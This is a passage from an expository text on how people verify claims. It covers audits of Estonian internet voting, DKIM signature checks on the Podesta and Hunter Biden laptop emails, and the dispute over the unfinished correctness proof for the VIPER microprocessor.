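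The check has also had flaws. Sutopo, Haines and Roenne found in *On the Auditability of the Estonian IVXV System* that the phone received only the second number of the pair. A corrupt voting application could use *r* for the first number and a different value, *r*′, for the second, and put *r*′ in the code. The phone would then display the right candidate. But on election night, decrypting the vote with the private key would produce *y*^(*r*′ − *r*) × *v*, which is almost certainly meaningless, and the system would discard the vote. The attack would have left invalid votes, and the system's maintainers said it had never happened. The code had been public for more than five years before anyone reported the flaw. Sutopo and colleagues blamed the delay on poor documentation, which made the system hard for outsiders to review.

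ODIHR (2023) describes another attack, which the cryptographer Olivier Pereira had published in 2021. A corrupt application submits the vote correctly and then crashes. The voter assumes the vote was lost and tries again. This time the application submits a vote for someone else but gives the phone the code for the first vote. ODIHR thought this would be difficult on a large scale without detection, but called the weakness a critical deficiency.

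Voters may vote online as often as they like, and only the last online vote counts. A paper vote overrides it. This protects people who voted while a relative or employer watched, but it means officials must discard some validly signed ballots. After voting ends, software at the State Electoral Office deletes the replaced votes and strips the signatures from the rest. ODIHR reported that no auditor checked this step in 2023 and warned that an insider who altered the system undetected could partly control which votes it removed.

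Kristjan Düüna examined the same gap in a master's thesis, *Improving the Verifiability and Transparency of Estonian Internet Voting*, supervised by Treier. The solution was a form of bookkeeping. Let *B*₁ be the ballots in the original box, *E* the technically invalid ones, *L*₁ those that voters replaced online, *L*₂ those they replaced on paper and *B*₂ the ballots that go forward to the count. Then

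*B*₂ = *B*₁ − (*E* ∪ *L*₁ ∪ *L*₂)

Auditors can compare the encrypted contents on each side without opening any vote. If someone has inserted a ballot, the two sides will differ. The office added this check to its auditing software for the 2024 European Parliament election.

**Shuffling and decryption.** The remaining ballots carry no names, but their order could still reveal who cast them. The office therefore shuffles them and disguises each one by multiplying its two numbers by *g*^*s* and *y*^*s*, for a new random *s*. The new pair looks different but contains the same vote. Since nobody can match the new ballots to the old ones, nobody can tell by looking whether a dishonest shuffler has replaced some. So the shuffling program also outputs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new ballots contain exactly the same votes as the old ones and reveals nothing else.

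Members of the State Electoral Office and its supervisor, the National Electoral Committee, hold nine shares of the private key and combine them to decrypt the votes on a computer with no network connection. They could still misreport the votes, so a second proof shows, without revealing the key, that decrypting with it produces the announced votes.

| Step | Who can check it | What a pass shows | What a judge must still trust |
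|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ballot | Officials, with auditors | The voter's key signed this ballot | The voter's computer and key |
| Phone check | The voter | The server holds a vote for the right candidate | The design of the check, and that the computer and phone are not both corrupt |
| Removal of replaced votes | Auditors, since 2024 | Every ballot went to the count or to a list of removed ballots | The lists, the auditors and their software |
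| Shuffling | Auditors | The shuffle changed no votes | The auditors and their software |
| Decryption | Auditors | The announced votes match the ballots | The auditors and their software |
| Published result | Anyone | The office signed this file | Every earlier step |

Anyone with the data and suitable software could technically check the shuffling and decryption proofs, as ODIHR observed in 2023. Under Estonian law, however, the State Electoral Office commissions the audits, for which it has used the accounting firm KPMG, and everyone else may only watch. Estonia's Supreme Court has ruled that the right to observe an election does not include a right to check the proofs. In its 2025 opinion, ODIHR said that watching was not enough for observers to establish that the online vote was accurate. The State Electoral Office's director, Arne Koitmäe, acknowledged in *Vote Secrecy and Voter Feedback*,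 written with Willemson and Vinkel, that the limited options for observing the count could undermine trust in remote voting.

### The 2023 election

The Conservative People's Party of Estonia (EKRE) had opposed online voting for years. In 2017 it went to court to stop the practice, according to ERR's *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*. On election night in 2023, with most polling stations reporting, EKRE led the Reform Party by 24.9 percent to 20.3. Officials finished decrypting the online votes shortly before midnight, more than three hours later than in 2019, because a new rule let people override an online vote on election day. They had not warned the public about the delay. When they added the online votes, Reform had 31.2 percent and EKRE 16.1.

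These figures imply that roughly 42 percent of online votes went to Reform and 8 percent to EKRE. The gap looks suspicious but is weak evidence of fraud, because a party that spends years telling its supporters that online voting is unsafe will do badly online even in an honest count.

EKRE's chairman, Martin Helme, asked for the system's logs and demanded to know which computers had opened the votes and whether anyone had audited them. The State Electoral Office released some logs, withheld others on security grounds, and explained that nobody had audited the computers because auditors could verify the output independently. It also offered to repeat the processing and counting in front of auditors appointed by EKRE.

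The party's complaints failed on procedure. The law gives complainants three days to file. Helme filed the first complaint in time but signed it alone, while EKRE needed three board members to sign, and he then confirmed that the complaint was personal. By the time two other board members signed, the deadline had passed, and the second complaint was late as well. The Supreme Court of Estonia (2023) denied both on March 30 without deciding whether the system was reliable, so a voter who suspected fraud would have learned from the judgment only that EKRE had missed the deadlines.

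The court added that the system was hard to understand, which had caused some mistrust, and that parliament had to regulate online voting more tightly. The governing majority moved many of the rules into law in May 2024, without opposition support.

The auditors' checks of the shuffle and decryption succeeded on March 6. ODIHR's experts, who had observed the election, found the online vote professional and transparent and the fraud claims unsubstantiated. ODIHR also reported mistakes, including an outdated voter register that led 63 people to vote in their former districts. None of its findings suggests that the wrong party won, but the removal of replaced votes was not audited, so the successful checks covered only some of the steps between casting a vote and the result.

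### Who trusts the system

ODIHR cites an academic study that put trust in online voting at 70 to 80 percent in earlier years. In April 2023 the polling firm Norstat found that 38 percent of respondents considered online voting unreliable, and 39.7 percent thought the elections could have been partly tampered with. EKRE commissioned that poll and the questions may have differed, so it is uncertain how far trust fell, but ODIHR also concluded that it had declined.

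Estonia's parties are divided over internet voting. Reform, the Social Democrats and Estonia 200 told ODIHR that they fully supported it. EKRE wants to suspend it in national elections until the party is satisfied that it is end-to-end verifiable. The Centre Party wants better security, and Isamaa, a conservative party, objects to the present checks and worries about coercion in care homes, which cryptographic proofs cannot detect. These three critical parties had 60.7 percent support combined in a Norstat poll of 4,000 voters completed in August 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *EKRE loses support and falls to fifth in Estonian poll* (2026). Critics of the system could therefore form the next government, although the figure does not measure distrust, since people choose parties for many reasons.

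Supporters mostly do not base their trust on the proofs either. The parties in favor cited the institutions in charge and the qualified auditor, and argued that nobody questions online banking. For *Creating trust and distrust in internet voting*, Dueñas-Cid and Romanov (2026) interviewed experts and had citizens sort statements about the system. They found that trust drew on habit, convenience and reliable institutions, while distrust mixed technical and political objections.

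This kind of trust can persist whether or not it is warranted. Estonians had high confidence in online voting during years when the phone check had an undiscovered flaw and nobody could easily verify that replaced votes had been removed.

Fixing a flaw does not necessarily reassure critics. Before the 2025 local elections, a newspaper article drew attention to Treier and Düüna's finding that someone could insert ballots during processing. Koitmäe replied that auditors had already used the new check in 2024. ERR's *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting* reported that the Centre Party's chairman, Mihhail Kõlvart, nevertheless said scientists had validated the party's doubts. Kõlvart had a point about the past, because officials had asked the public to trust a step they could not easily show to be honest. But the finding had led to stronger evidence for the current system.

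The courts have given individual critics little help in testing official claims. Märt Põder, an election observer, complained in June 2025 that the State Electoral Office had published a false statement about what the 2023 audit covered. The Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) agreed that one purpose of audits is to ensure public trust and that the National Electoral Committee had the power to order a correction. But the court held that an observer could not force the committee to investigate, and so did not decide whether the statement was true.

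Põder had more success in 2026. *Estonia's mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (Baltic News) reports that the committee had narrowly rejected phone voting in 2025 over concerns about auditing. On October 29, 2026, the committee approved it for the 2027 parliamentary election. Põder and the NGO Ausad Valimised ("Fair Elections") sued, and the Supreme Court overturned the decision in late November. *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia's 2027 parliamentary elections* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the court's main concern was distribution through Google's and Apple's app stores, on terms that Estonian law would not govern. That concern was about how voters get the software, which cryptography does not check. Voting by computer will continue.

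### Should every citizen be able to check?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view in 2009, when it ruled on voting computers that roughly two million people had used in the 2005 federal election. The machines kept no paper record of individual votes. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge, and that official testing and security measures could not replace this check. It let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence of errors, and said electronic machines could be lawful if voters had another way to check them, such as a paper record.

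Estonia's system would fail this test. Anyone can use the phone check, but few people could explain why it works, and checking a proof of shuffling takes expertise as well as data that the public does not receive. Members of Estonia's parliament told ODIHR that they had never discussed in detail how constitutional principles apply to online voting, and a main reason was apparently that few people could grasp the technicalities.

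The German principle, however, is a poor predictor of whether people will believe a result. Many Estonians trust a count they cannot follow, while most Republicans still rejected the 2020 result after Georgia had counted its ballots by a method any adult could understand. The stronger argument for the principle is that almost any citizen can watch a paper count and object to cheating, so officials cannot control the checking by choosing the experts. But no citizen can watch every polling station, so voters in a paper election must still trust observers elsewhere.

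Defenders of cryptographic voting can therefore reply that citizens only need to be able to choose whom to trust. If each party appointed its own experts, an EKRE voter who didn't understand a zero-knowledge proof could rely on EKRE's cryptographer to confirm that it was valid. That expert would be an opposed checker, whose approval is strong evidence even to someone who distrusts the government.

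The offer of a repeat count in March 2023 came close to this arrangement. The Supreme Court's judgment does not mention any auditors appointed by EKRE, and the party went on to file its second complaint. That complaint was largely about the Information System Authority's control of the server that had collected the votes. A repeat count would have started from the ballot box that the agency handed over, so refusing the offer would not necessarily show bad faith. EKRE also relied on an expert, Kalevi Koplik, who argued that the State Electoral Office could not detect an attack by insiders at that earlier stage. A critical opinion from a party's own expert is weak evidence by itself, but ODIHR later supported part of it by reporting that nobody audits the configuration of the agency's servers before an election.

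Supporters of the system point out that EKRE was in government from April 2019 to January 2021 and could have investigated online voting then. That weakens the party's claim that officials shut it out, although having been in government is not the same as having a right to inspect each election.

Independent experts have been much better at improving the system than at settling the dispute. Academics found the flaw in the phone check and devised the test for inserted ballots. In *What's (still) wrong with Estonian e-voting?* (2023), Põder describes writing an independent tool to verify votes. None of them spoke for a party whose voters were waiting to hear its conclusion, so their work provides little evidence about whether a party's own expert could persuade its supporters.

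In a fair trial of the idea, the parties would name their experts before the election and agree on what would count as a failure, and the experts would run their own software on the evidence from every stage. ODIHR has recommended that Estonia consider letting observers run universal checks. Such a trial would reduce secrecy, because checking that replaced votes were removed requires the signed ballots, which identify the voters. Party experts who saw those ballots would learn who had voted online and who had voted more than once, including people who had voted again to escape pressure.

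## Signed emails: the Podesta leak and the Hunter Biden laptop

Most email carries a hidden digital signature. Mail providers introduced these signatures to stop spam, but they normally stay valid indefinitely, so anyone can use them years later to test whether a leaked message is genuine. The test is free and needs no cooperation from officials, which makes it much easier to repeat than the checks on Georgia's or Estonia's votes. In 2016 it clearly showed that an embarrassing email from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was genuine. It later verified thousands of emails from a laptop linked to Joe Biden's son Hunter, but much of the argument about the laptop was about other questions.

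### How a mail server signs a message

The system is called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), and Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the procedure. When someone sends a message from Gmail, Google's server first computes a hash of the text, a short number that changes if the text changes. It then computes a second hash, *h*, from the first one and a list of chosen headers, such as the sender, date and subject. The server has a secret number *d* and publishes two others, *n* and *e*. It attaches to the message the signature

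*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone can then compute *s*^*e* mod *n*. If the result equals the hash of the message in front of them, the signature is valid.

Forging a signature without *d* is impractical only if *n* is large enough. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recalls on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2020) that Google was still using 512-bit keys in 2012. The researcher Zachary Harris showed that rented computers could crack such a key in hours, and forged emails from Google's founders. Google then moved to longer keys.

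The public keys are in the internet's domain name directory, under the sender's domain. Domain owners eventually remove old keys, so checking an old email may require a saved copy of the key, which the judge must also trust. Google made this easier by using one key from 2012 to 2016, which people stored in several places. Volunteers have since built *The DKIM Public Key Archive*, a collection of about a million keys.

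Changing one word of the signed text breaks the signature, but changing a header outside the signed list doesn't. The sending domain's settings determine whether harmless differences in spacing also break it. A rarely used option lets the server sign only the first part of a message, which allows anyone to add text at the end without breaking the signature. Printouts, PDFs and copies forwarded in the usual way don't keep the signature.

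A failed check is much weaker evidence than a successful one. ProPublica, which used a related signature in 2017 to check emails from Donald Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz, warns that mail servers often make tiny changes to messages and that domains replace their keys. Either can cause a genuine email to fail the check.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's secret key signed this content, but not who typed the message, since other people may have had access to the account. According to Crocker and colleagues, DKIM is not "intended to provide strong cryptographic proof about authorship or contents," and a server can correctly sign a message full of lies. A signature on one email also does not authenticate the others in the same collection.

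People who argue about a leaked email may therefore be arguing about different things.

| Dispute | Question | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did this domain's server send exactly this message? | The signature |
| Provenance | Who obtained the message, how, and who has handled it since? | Access records, forensic examination, testimony |
| Significance | Is the message true, and what does it mean? | Other documents, witnesses |

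### The Podesta emails

In October 2016 WikiLeaks was publishing emails stolen from the Gmail account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. One email, which named the Democratic official Donna Brazile as its author, gave the campaign a question about the death penalty shortly before a televised town hall that March, where a similar question was asked. Its subject line was about getting questions in advance. When the anchor Megyn Kelly asked Brazile about the email, Brazile replied, "I have seen so many doctored emails," and called Kelly's information false (Fox News, *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*).

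Robert Graham, a security researcher, tested the email in Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016). He downloaded the raw message from WikiLeaks and opened it in an ordinary email program with a free add-on, which reported a valid signature. When he typed "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" at the top, the check failed. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed.

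Unless WikiLeaks or the hackers had the campaign's key, the check ruled out the accusation that mattered, that they had altered the message after the campaign's server signed it. It did not show that Brazile had written anything. The signature belonged to hillaryclinton.com, and the signed headers included the ones that mark a reply, so the message was probably the campaign's answer with Brazile's text quoted in it. In a 2017 essay in *Time*, Brazile acknowledged that she had shared possible town hall topics with the campaign and called sending the emails a mistake.

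Some of Graham's readers objected that Russia might have stolen the key, or cracked it because it was only 1,024 bits long. Others replied that Google ran the campaign's mail and would have guarded the key well. The bounty could not settle this, because an intelligence agency with the key probably would not reveal it for $600. Another reader, who disliked "blindly trusting," tried to repeat the test at home, but the program displayed "validating..." and never finished.

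Several people did check the signatures. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, reported good signatures on a couple of messages, including one that suggested Clinton had picked Tim Kaine as her running mate a year early. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had treated that email's authenticity as uncertain. Graham wrote a rebuttal, which Baker (2016) circulated to a cryptography mailing list under the same title as Levine's message. The intelligence commentator Malcolm Nance had tweeted that the collection contained "obvious forgeries." Cryptosmith's *#PodestaEmails are NOT obvious fakes* reports that the headers of about a dozen emails looked correct.

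The largest test covered nearly 23,000 emails. About a quarter passed and another quarter failed, and most of the others presumably had no signature to check. The Daily Caller News Foundation's headline, *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*, overstated the result, because the test could not show whether most of the emails had been altered. For the emails that passed, no one had to trust a conservative news outlet, since a Clinton supporter could run the same check.

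Journalists found such checks persuasive. Green notes that the Associated Press used DKIM in 2018 to verify leaked emails that tied a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr., and released its own checking tool. But the signatures may not have been essential in 2016. Specter, Park and Green point out in *KeyForge* that reporters would have worked hard to authenticate such newsworthy emails anyway, for example by comparing them with known times and places.

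### The laptop emails in October 2020

Three weeks before the 2020 election, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop Hunter Biden had left at a Delaware repair shop. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani had supplied them. In one, from April 2015, Vadym Pozharskyi of the Ukrainian gas company Burisma thanked Hunter Biden, who sat on the company's board, for the chance to meet his father.

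The newspaper published this email as a PDF, which has no signature. In Errata Security (2020), Graham observed that Pozharskyi had used Gmail, so the original should have had a valid signature, and that releasing the raw file would take no special skill. Graham found it odd that nobody had done so. The suspicion was reasonable, because people with a genuine email have every reason to release proof that a forger could not provide. The email was genuine, though, and later that month its signature persuaded Graham, who had received a copy with its headers and, according to Washington Examiner's *Forensic analysis of Hunter Biden laptop by ex-FBI agent finds ‘no evidence’*, called it verified "beyond a shadow of a doubt."

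By then many people had heard a different objection, made by 51 former intelligence officials. On October 19, Clapper, Hayden, Panetta and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails* that the emails' emergence had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation." They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement.

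The officials' letter was mainly about how the emails had surfaced, and a valid signature could not have refuted it. The officials noted that Russia had spread both accurate and false information in 2016, so the emails could have been genuine and still part of a Russian operation. But the letter's caveats were lost in public debate. Joe Biden called the newspaper's reporting disinformation and a "Russian plant," and NPR later had to correct a statement that intelligence officials had discredited the story. The signature on the Pozharskyi email was good evidence against Biden's charge of disinformation, at least for that email.

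Nor could the signature show whether the meeting had happened. Biden's campaign denied it, citing his official schedules from the time.

### The forensic examinations

In 2021 The Washington Post obtained a copy of the laptop's data from a Republican researcher who had once worked for Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The newspaper gave it to Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, who worked separately. The Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that between them they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, about 17 percent.

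Most of the other emails could have lacked a usable signature for innocent reasons. Some mail servers did not sign messages, and a sender's own copy normally has no signature because the server adds it when it sends the message. The experts checked the drive in other ways and found no clear evidence of tampering. But people had handled it so carelessly that important files were damaged, and Williams wrote that key evidence for detecting tampering was missing.

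Verifying 22,000 of the emails does little to authenticate the remaining 107,000, because the signed emails are not a random sample. A risk-limiting audit, by contrast, can support a conclusion about ballots nobody examined because the auditors choose their sample at random. If somebody had added ten invented messages to the drive, those ten would have been unsigned, and all 22,000 genuine signatures would still have passed. For unsigned emails, The Washington Post looked for outside confirmation, such as bank documents, other recipients' copies and Swedish government records about an office that Hunter Biden had rented.

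Other examiners were more confident. One hired by the Washington Examiner declared the drive authentic in 2022, based on signatures, device identifiers, and thousands of personal photos and videos. CBS News' *Copy of what's believed to be Hunter Biden's laptop data turned over* describes an examination of what the repair shop owner's lawyer said was an exact copy of the data given to the FBI. The examiners found no sign of tampering and no new files from after April 2019, when the shop received the laptop. Earlier press reports said some copies that had passed through political operatives did contain later data. Hunter Biden's lawyer responded that people were spreading "infected and distorted data," but didn't address the examiners' findings.

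These results conflict less than they seem to, because "the laptop" could mean the machine, the shop's copy or a later copy. Someone could reasonably accept the machine as authentic but doubt a later copy. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee ignored this difference when they wrote that the laptop's contents "have since been authenticated."

People could still disagree about what an authentic email meant. A 2017 message about a deal with a Chinese energy company included the line "10 held by H for the big guy?" Tony Bobulinski, a former business partner who received it, told CBS News that "H" was Hunter Biden and "the big guy" was Joe Biden. James Gilliar, who wrote it, told the Wall Street Journal that Joe Biden was not involved. A signature could show that Gilliar's mail server had sent those words, but not which man was right.

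### The laptop in court

Hunter Biden went on trial in June 2024, accused of lying about his drug use to buy a gun. Prosecutors used text messages from the laptop as evidence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that FBI agent Erika Jensen testified that the laptop's serial number matched Apple's records. The transcript in emptywheel's *Special Agent Erika Jensen Did Not Look, and Did Not Find, Evidence* shows that the defense asked whether Jensen had checked if anyone tampered with the files before the FBI received the laptop. Jensen had not. A prosecutor then asked whether Jensen had seen any evidence of tampering, and Jensen said no.

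The blog, which was hostile to the prosecution, dismissed that second answer as useless. The answer was at best weak evidence, because an agent who had not looked for tampering would probably have given it whether or not any had occurred.

In a May 2024 filing, special counsel David Weiss called doubts about the laptop a "conspiracy theory," according to Cohen and Lybrand of CNN. He also wrote that the defense had had the raw data since September 2023 and had provided no evidence of manipulation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which quotes the filing at length. Hunter Biden's lawyers had full access to the data and a strong motive to find altered files. Their failure to produce any is stronger evidence than Jensen's testimony, though weaker than an explicit admission, since defense lawyers may keep quiet for tactical reasons.

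emptywheel (2024) asked the judge to release the FBI's forensic reports, noting that the data extracted from the shop's copy was 62 percent larger than the data from the laptop. The difference is a reason to examine the two sets of data separately, though it doesn't prove tampering.

The jury convicted Hunter Biden on all three counts. The verdict provides little evidence about the business emails that had made the laptop famous, because the case was about drugs and a gun, and Jensen had reviewed only a few emails.

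### Should old signatures expire?

Green, who verified emails for The Washington Post, had argued two years earlier that such checks should be made impossible. In the 2020 blog post, Green asked Google to replace its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old secret keys, so that anyone could forge an old email with a valid signature. In the formula for a reported pass, *a* would then rise from almost 0 to about 1, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.

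One argument against DKIM's lasting signatures is that they give thieves and blackmailers a proof of authenticity that Google's customers never requested. A signature only needs to be verifiable until the message arrives. Specter, Park and Green add that Jon Callas, one of DKIM's original authors, has called the lasting proof an unintended design flaw.

Some of the post's readers thought it was a useful accident because they wanted to authenticate politicians' emails. They pointed out that signatures also protect people against forgeries. One worried that a blackmailer could use a published key to sign an invented email, and that many people would believe it because the signature was valid. Green answered the general objection to publishing keys by saying that people who want lasting proof can sign their messages deliberately. Green conceded that publishing keys would not stop thieves who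 released emails before the key became public, but it would protect years of old messages in a mailbox that someone broke into today.

Replacing keys so frequently is difficult because administrators often update the directory by hand and other computers store outdated entries. Specter and colleagues therefore designed a system in which one long-lived public key covers many short-lived signing keys. After a delay, the server publishes a small amount of data that lets anyone forge the expired signatures. A few administrators already publish their old keys under the existing system, and diziet (2023) announced a free tool in *DKIM* that automates this.

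If Google had published its 2012–2016 key before October 2020, the signature on Pozharskyi's email would have been worthless as evidence. Graham would have had no quick way to confirm the message, and people disputing its authenticity would have had to rely on the same kinds of records and witnesses as people disputing whether the meeting took place.

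## The VIPER microprocessor: a lawsuit over what "proved" means

In the late 1980s the British Ministry of Defence developed a microprocessor called VIPER, and the companies selling it advertised a mathematical proof that its design was correct. One of them sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the claim of a proof was a misrepresentation. The case never reached a hearing, but researchers had already examined each link in the proof, so it is fairly clear what the ministry had and hadn't proved. Computer scientists had been arguing since 1979 about whether such proofs deserved much confidence.

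### Two arguments against proving programs correct

According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing proved in 1948 that a small program met its specification. McCarthy had argued since 1962 that programmers should write proofs instead of debugging, because no feasible number of test runs can show that a program always works.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that this misunderstands why people believe mathematics. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes, simplify it, generalize it and use it in their own work. People come to trust a theorem that survives this for long enough. Proofs about programs, they argued, are long and dull, so nobody passes them around or builds on them, and readers can only take them on faith or ignore them. They also argued that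 real programs keep changing and are hard to specify. Some practitioners were relieved. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor* that the article had shown him why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

Defenders of program proofs replied that a computer can check them. McCarthy (1985) argued that a proof is by definition something a machine can check, so a proof, unlike a test suite, can be debugged once and for all. This answers much of the objection, because although people may never discuss a particular million-step proof, they can examine the program that checked it. That program gets more scrutiny with every proof it handles, though proof assistants have had errors too. The reply doesn't cover the specification, which people still have to read and judge.

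The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra supported formal proof but did not want machines involved. He called the 1979 paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages," but he agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing and wanted short ones that people could understand. Leslie Lamport complained in another *Letter to the Editor* that the paper offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive advocates.

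The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification: the very idea* (1988). He argued that logic can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. A proof about a model of the machine guarantees nothing about the machine itself unless the model is accurate, and only observation can show that it is. Fetzer concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory.

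Ten computer scientists answered in *Editorial Process Verification* that verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. Others attacked the stronger claim that verifying a program is impossible. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that verification compares a program with a specification, so if every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step. This refutes the claim as worded, but such a specification is useless to anyone who has to rely on the program. Neither reply refutes Fetzer's narrower point about machines. But that point applies equally to bridges, and engineers still calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. A proof can rule out mistakes in the design, while broken parts and inaccurate models have to be caught by other checks.

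### Four descriptions of one chip

A team at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), the ministry's laboratory in Malvern, designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. John Cullyer led the team, whose other members were John Kershaw and Clive Pygott. A microprocessor has too many combinations of inputs and internal states to test them all, and installing three copies does not protect against a design mistake that all three share. The team therefore kept the chip simple, made it stop when it detected an error, and set out to prove the design correct.

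MacKenzie (1996) explains in *Knowing Machines* that proving the whole design in one step was impossible with the methods of the time. The team instead wrote four descriptions, each more detailed than the last, and planned to prove that each agreed with the one before it.

- **Top level:** how each instruction changes the chip's memory and registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on).
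- **Major-state machine:** the phases of carrying out an instruction, such as fetching it or reading from memory.
- **Block model:** the main components, including the unit that does arithmetic, and how they connect.
- **Gate level:** the individual logic gates, in enough detail to manufacture the chip.

Cullyer proved the first link by hand in three weeks. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge to repeat the proof with a proof assistant called HOL. Cohn (1987) reported in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* that she had succeeded, after six months' work and more than a million inference steps. She also found an error in the major-state description that invalidated Cullyer's proof. In that description, the chip checked whether the previous instruction was illegal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have this fault, because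 the manufacturers had not worked from that description. For the same reason, a proof about the description showed little about the chips.

Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the block model, which made the first proof irrelevant to the main argument. The designers had given part of the block model as a drawing, which she had to translate into logic. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible results from the mistake. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn says she found the error only by unsystematic inspection.

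After about seven million inferences she had worked out what the block model did for each instruction. She had not proved that this was what the top level required. Addition shows what was missing. Let *a* and *b* be two 32-bit words read as whole numbers, and let *s* and *t* be their leftmost bits. The top level copies each leftmost bit into an extra position before adding, which gives

(*a* + 2³²*s*) + (*b* + 2³²*t*)

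and keeps the last 32 bits. The block model computes *a* + *b* and keeps the last 32 bits. Keeping the last 32 bits means taking the remainder after division by 2³², so the extra terms vanish and the answers agree. A person can see this in a minute, but HOL had no library of facts about strings of bits from which to derive it, and other instructions were much less obvious. Cohn stopped in 1988, partly because finishing would have taken a lot more work for little research interest.

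RSRE used simulation for the last link, from blocks to gates. Trying every input was impossible, but many inputs don't affect the output. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. Pygott's method, "intelligent exhaustion," used this to cover many cases with one test. It found errors in early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

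NASA commissioned a review of this work from Computational Logic, a firm in Austin, Texas. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that nobody had proved the 6,000 or so test patterns covered every case. RSRE had also checked the arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the assembled 32-bit unit. The simulations used a different language from Cohn's proofs, with only a hand translation between them.

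| Link | Method | Status in the NASA review |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Hand proof, then machine proof | Proved by machine, but not used in the final argument |
| Top level to block model | Machine proof | Unfinished |
| Block model to gates | Simulation | No proof that the tests covered every case |

Even a complete chain would have left out parts of how VIPER was meant to work. The top-level specification did not mention the reset signal or that the chip should halt if its memory took too long to respond. It also did not define signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that the chip would stop exactly when the sum of two signed numbers was too large, although stopping on overflow was one of its safety features.

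### Selling the proof

RSRE's account of VIPER at the end of 1986 said that formal methods had been used "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification," but also that part of the proof was still under construction. Accounts published soon afterward omitted this qualification. Charter Technologies, the small English firm that sold VIPER's software tools, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification in a brochure, and another company's promotional article said the same of the gate-level design. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip." In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see VIPER in critical military equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record.

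Cohn delivered her report on the unfinished proof to RSRE the following month. She later wrote that one could call the claim about the gates false, and that such assurances "could have catastrophic results" if people took them to mean that the design could not fail. She guessed, stressing that this was not an expert opinion, that this kind of proof still contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems compared with staff training, mechanical parts and everything else that can go wrong.

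RSRE did not immediately adopt her caution. The abstract of *Dependable systems using `VIPER´* (Kershaw, 1989) says that "a complete chain of proof exists" between the gates and the specification. Kershaw may have been counting simulation as proof. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's review, he accepted that Cohn's proof was incomplete, but said careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips made him confident in the design. He also conceded Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device. Brock and Hunt made a less philosophical complaint, listing steps that could have been proved but had not been.

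The first civilian customer was Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in an A$12 million railway signalling and crossing project. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening to sue over alleged misrepresentation, in an article that Windley (1990) passed on to HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. According to the article, Charter claimed not to have seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, a year after RSRE received them. Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had asked for a meeting about what the ministry could guarantee, but the ministry had cancelled it. The ministry called the dispute "a matter of interpretation of the words."

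Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991. The ministry contested the suit vigorously, and Charter ran out of money before a judge could hear it. Hansard records that in June, in answer to an MP's question, the ministry said it had received no representations from Charter's liquidators.

By then nobody had found a fault in the chip's design, as the ministry told Parliament in May 1991 (Hansard, 1991). The ministry called VIPER the best available microprocessor for safety-critical work and added that none of its own safety-critical systems used one.

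### Where later verified systems went wrong

VIPER is a poor test of what proofs are worth, because its proof was unfinished. Two studies from the 2010s looked at software whose developers had completed the proofs they announced.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. One was CompCert, whose developers had used a proof assistant to prove that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a valid program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

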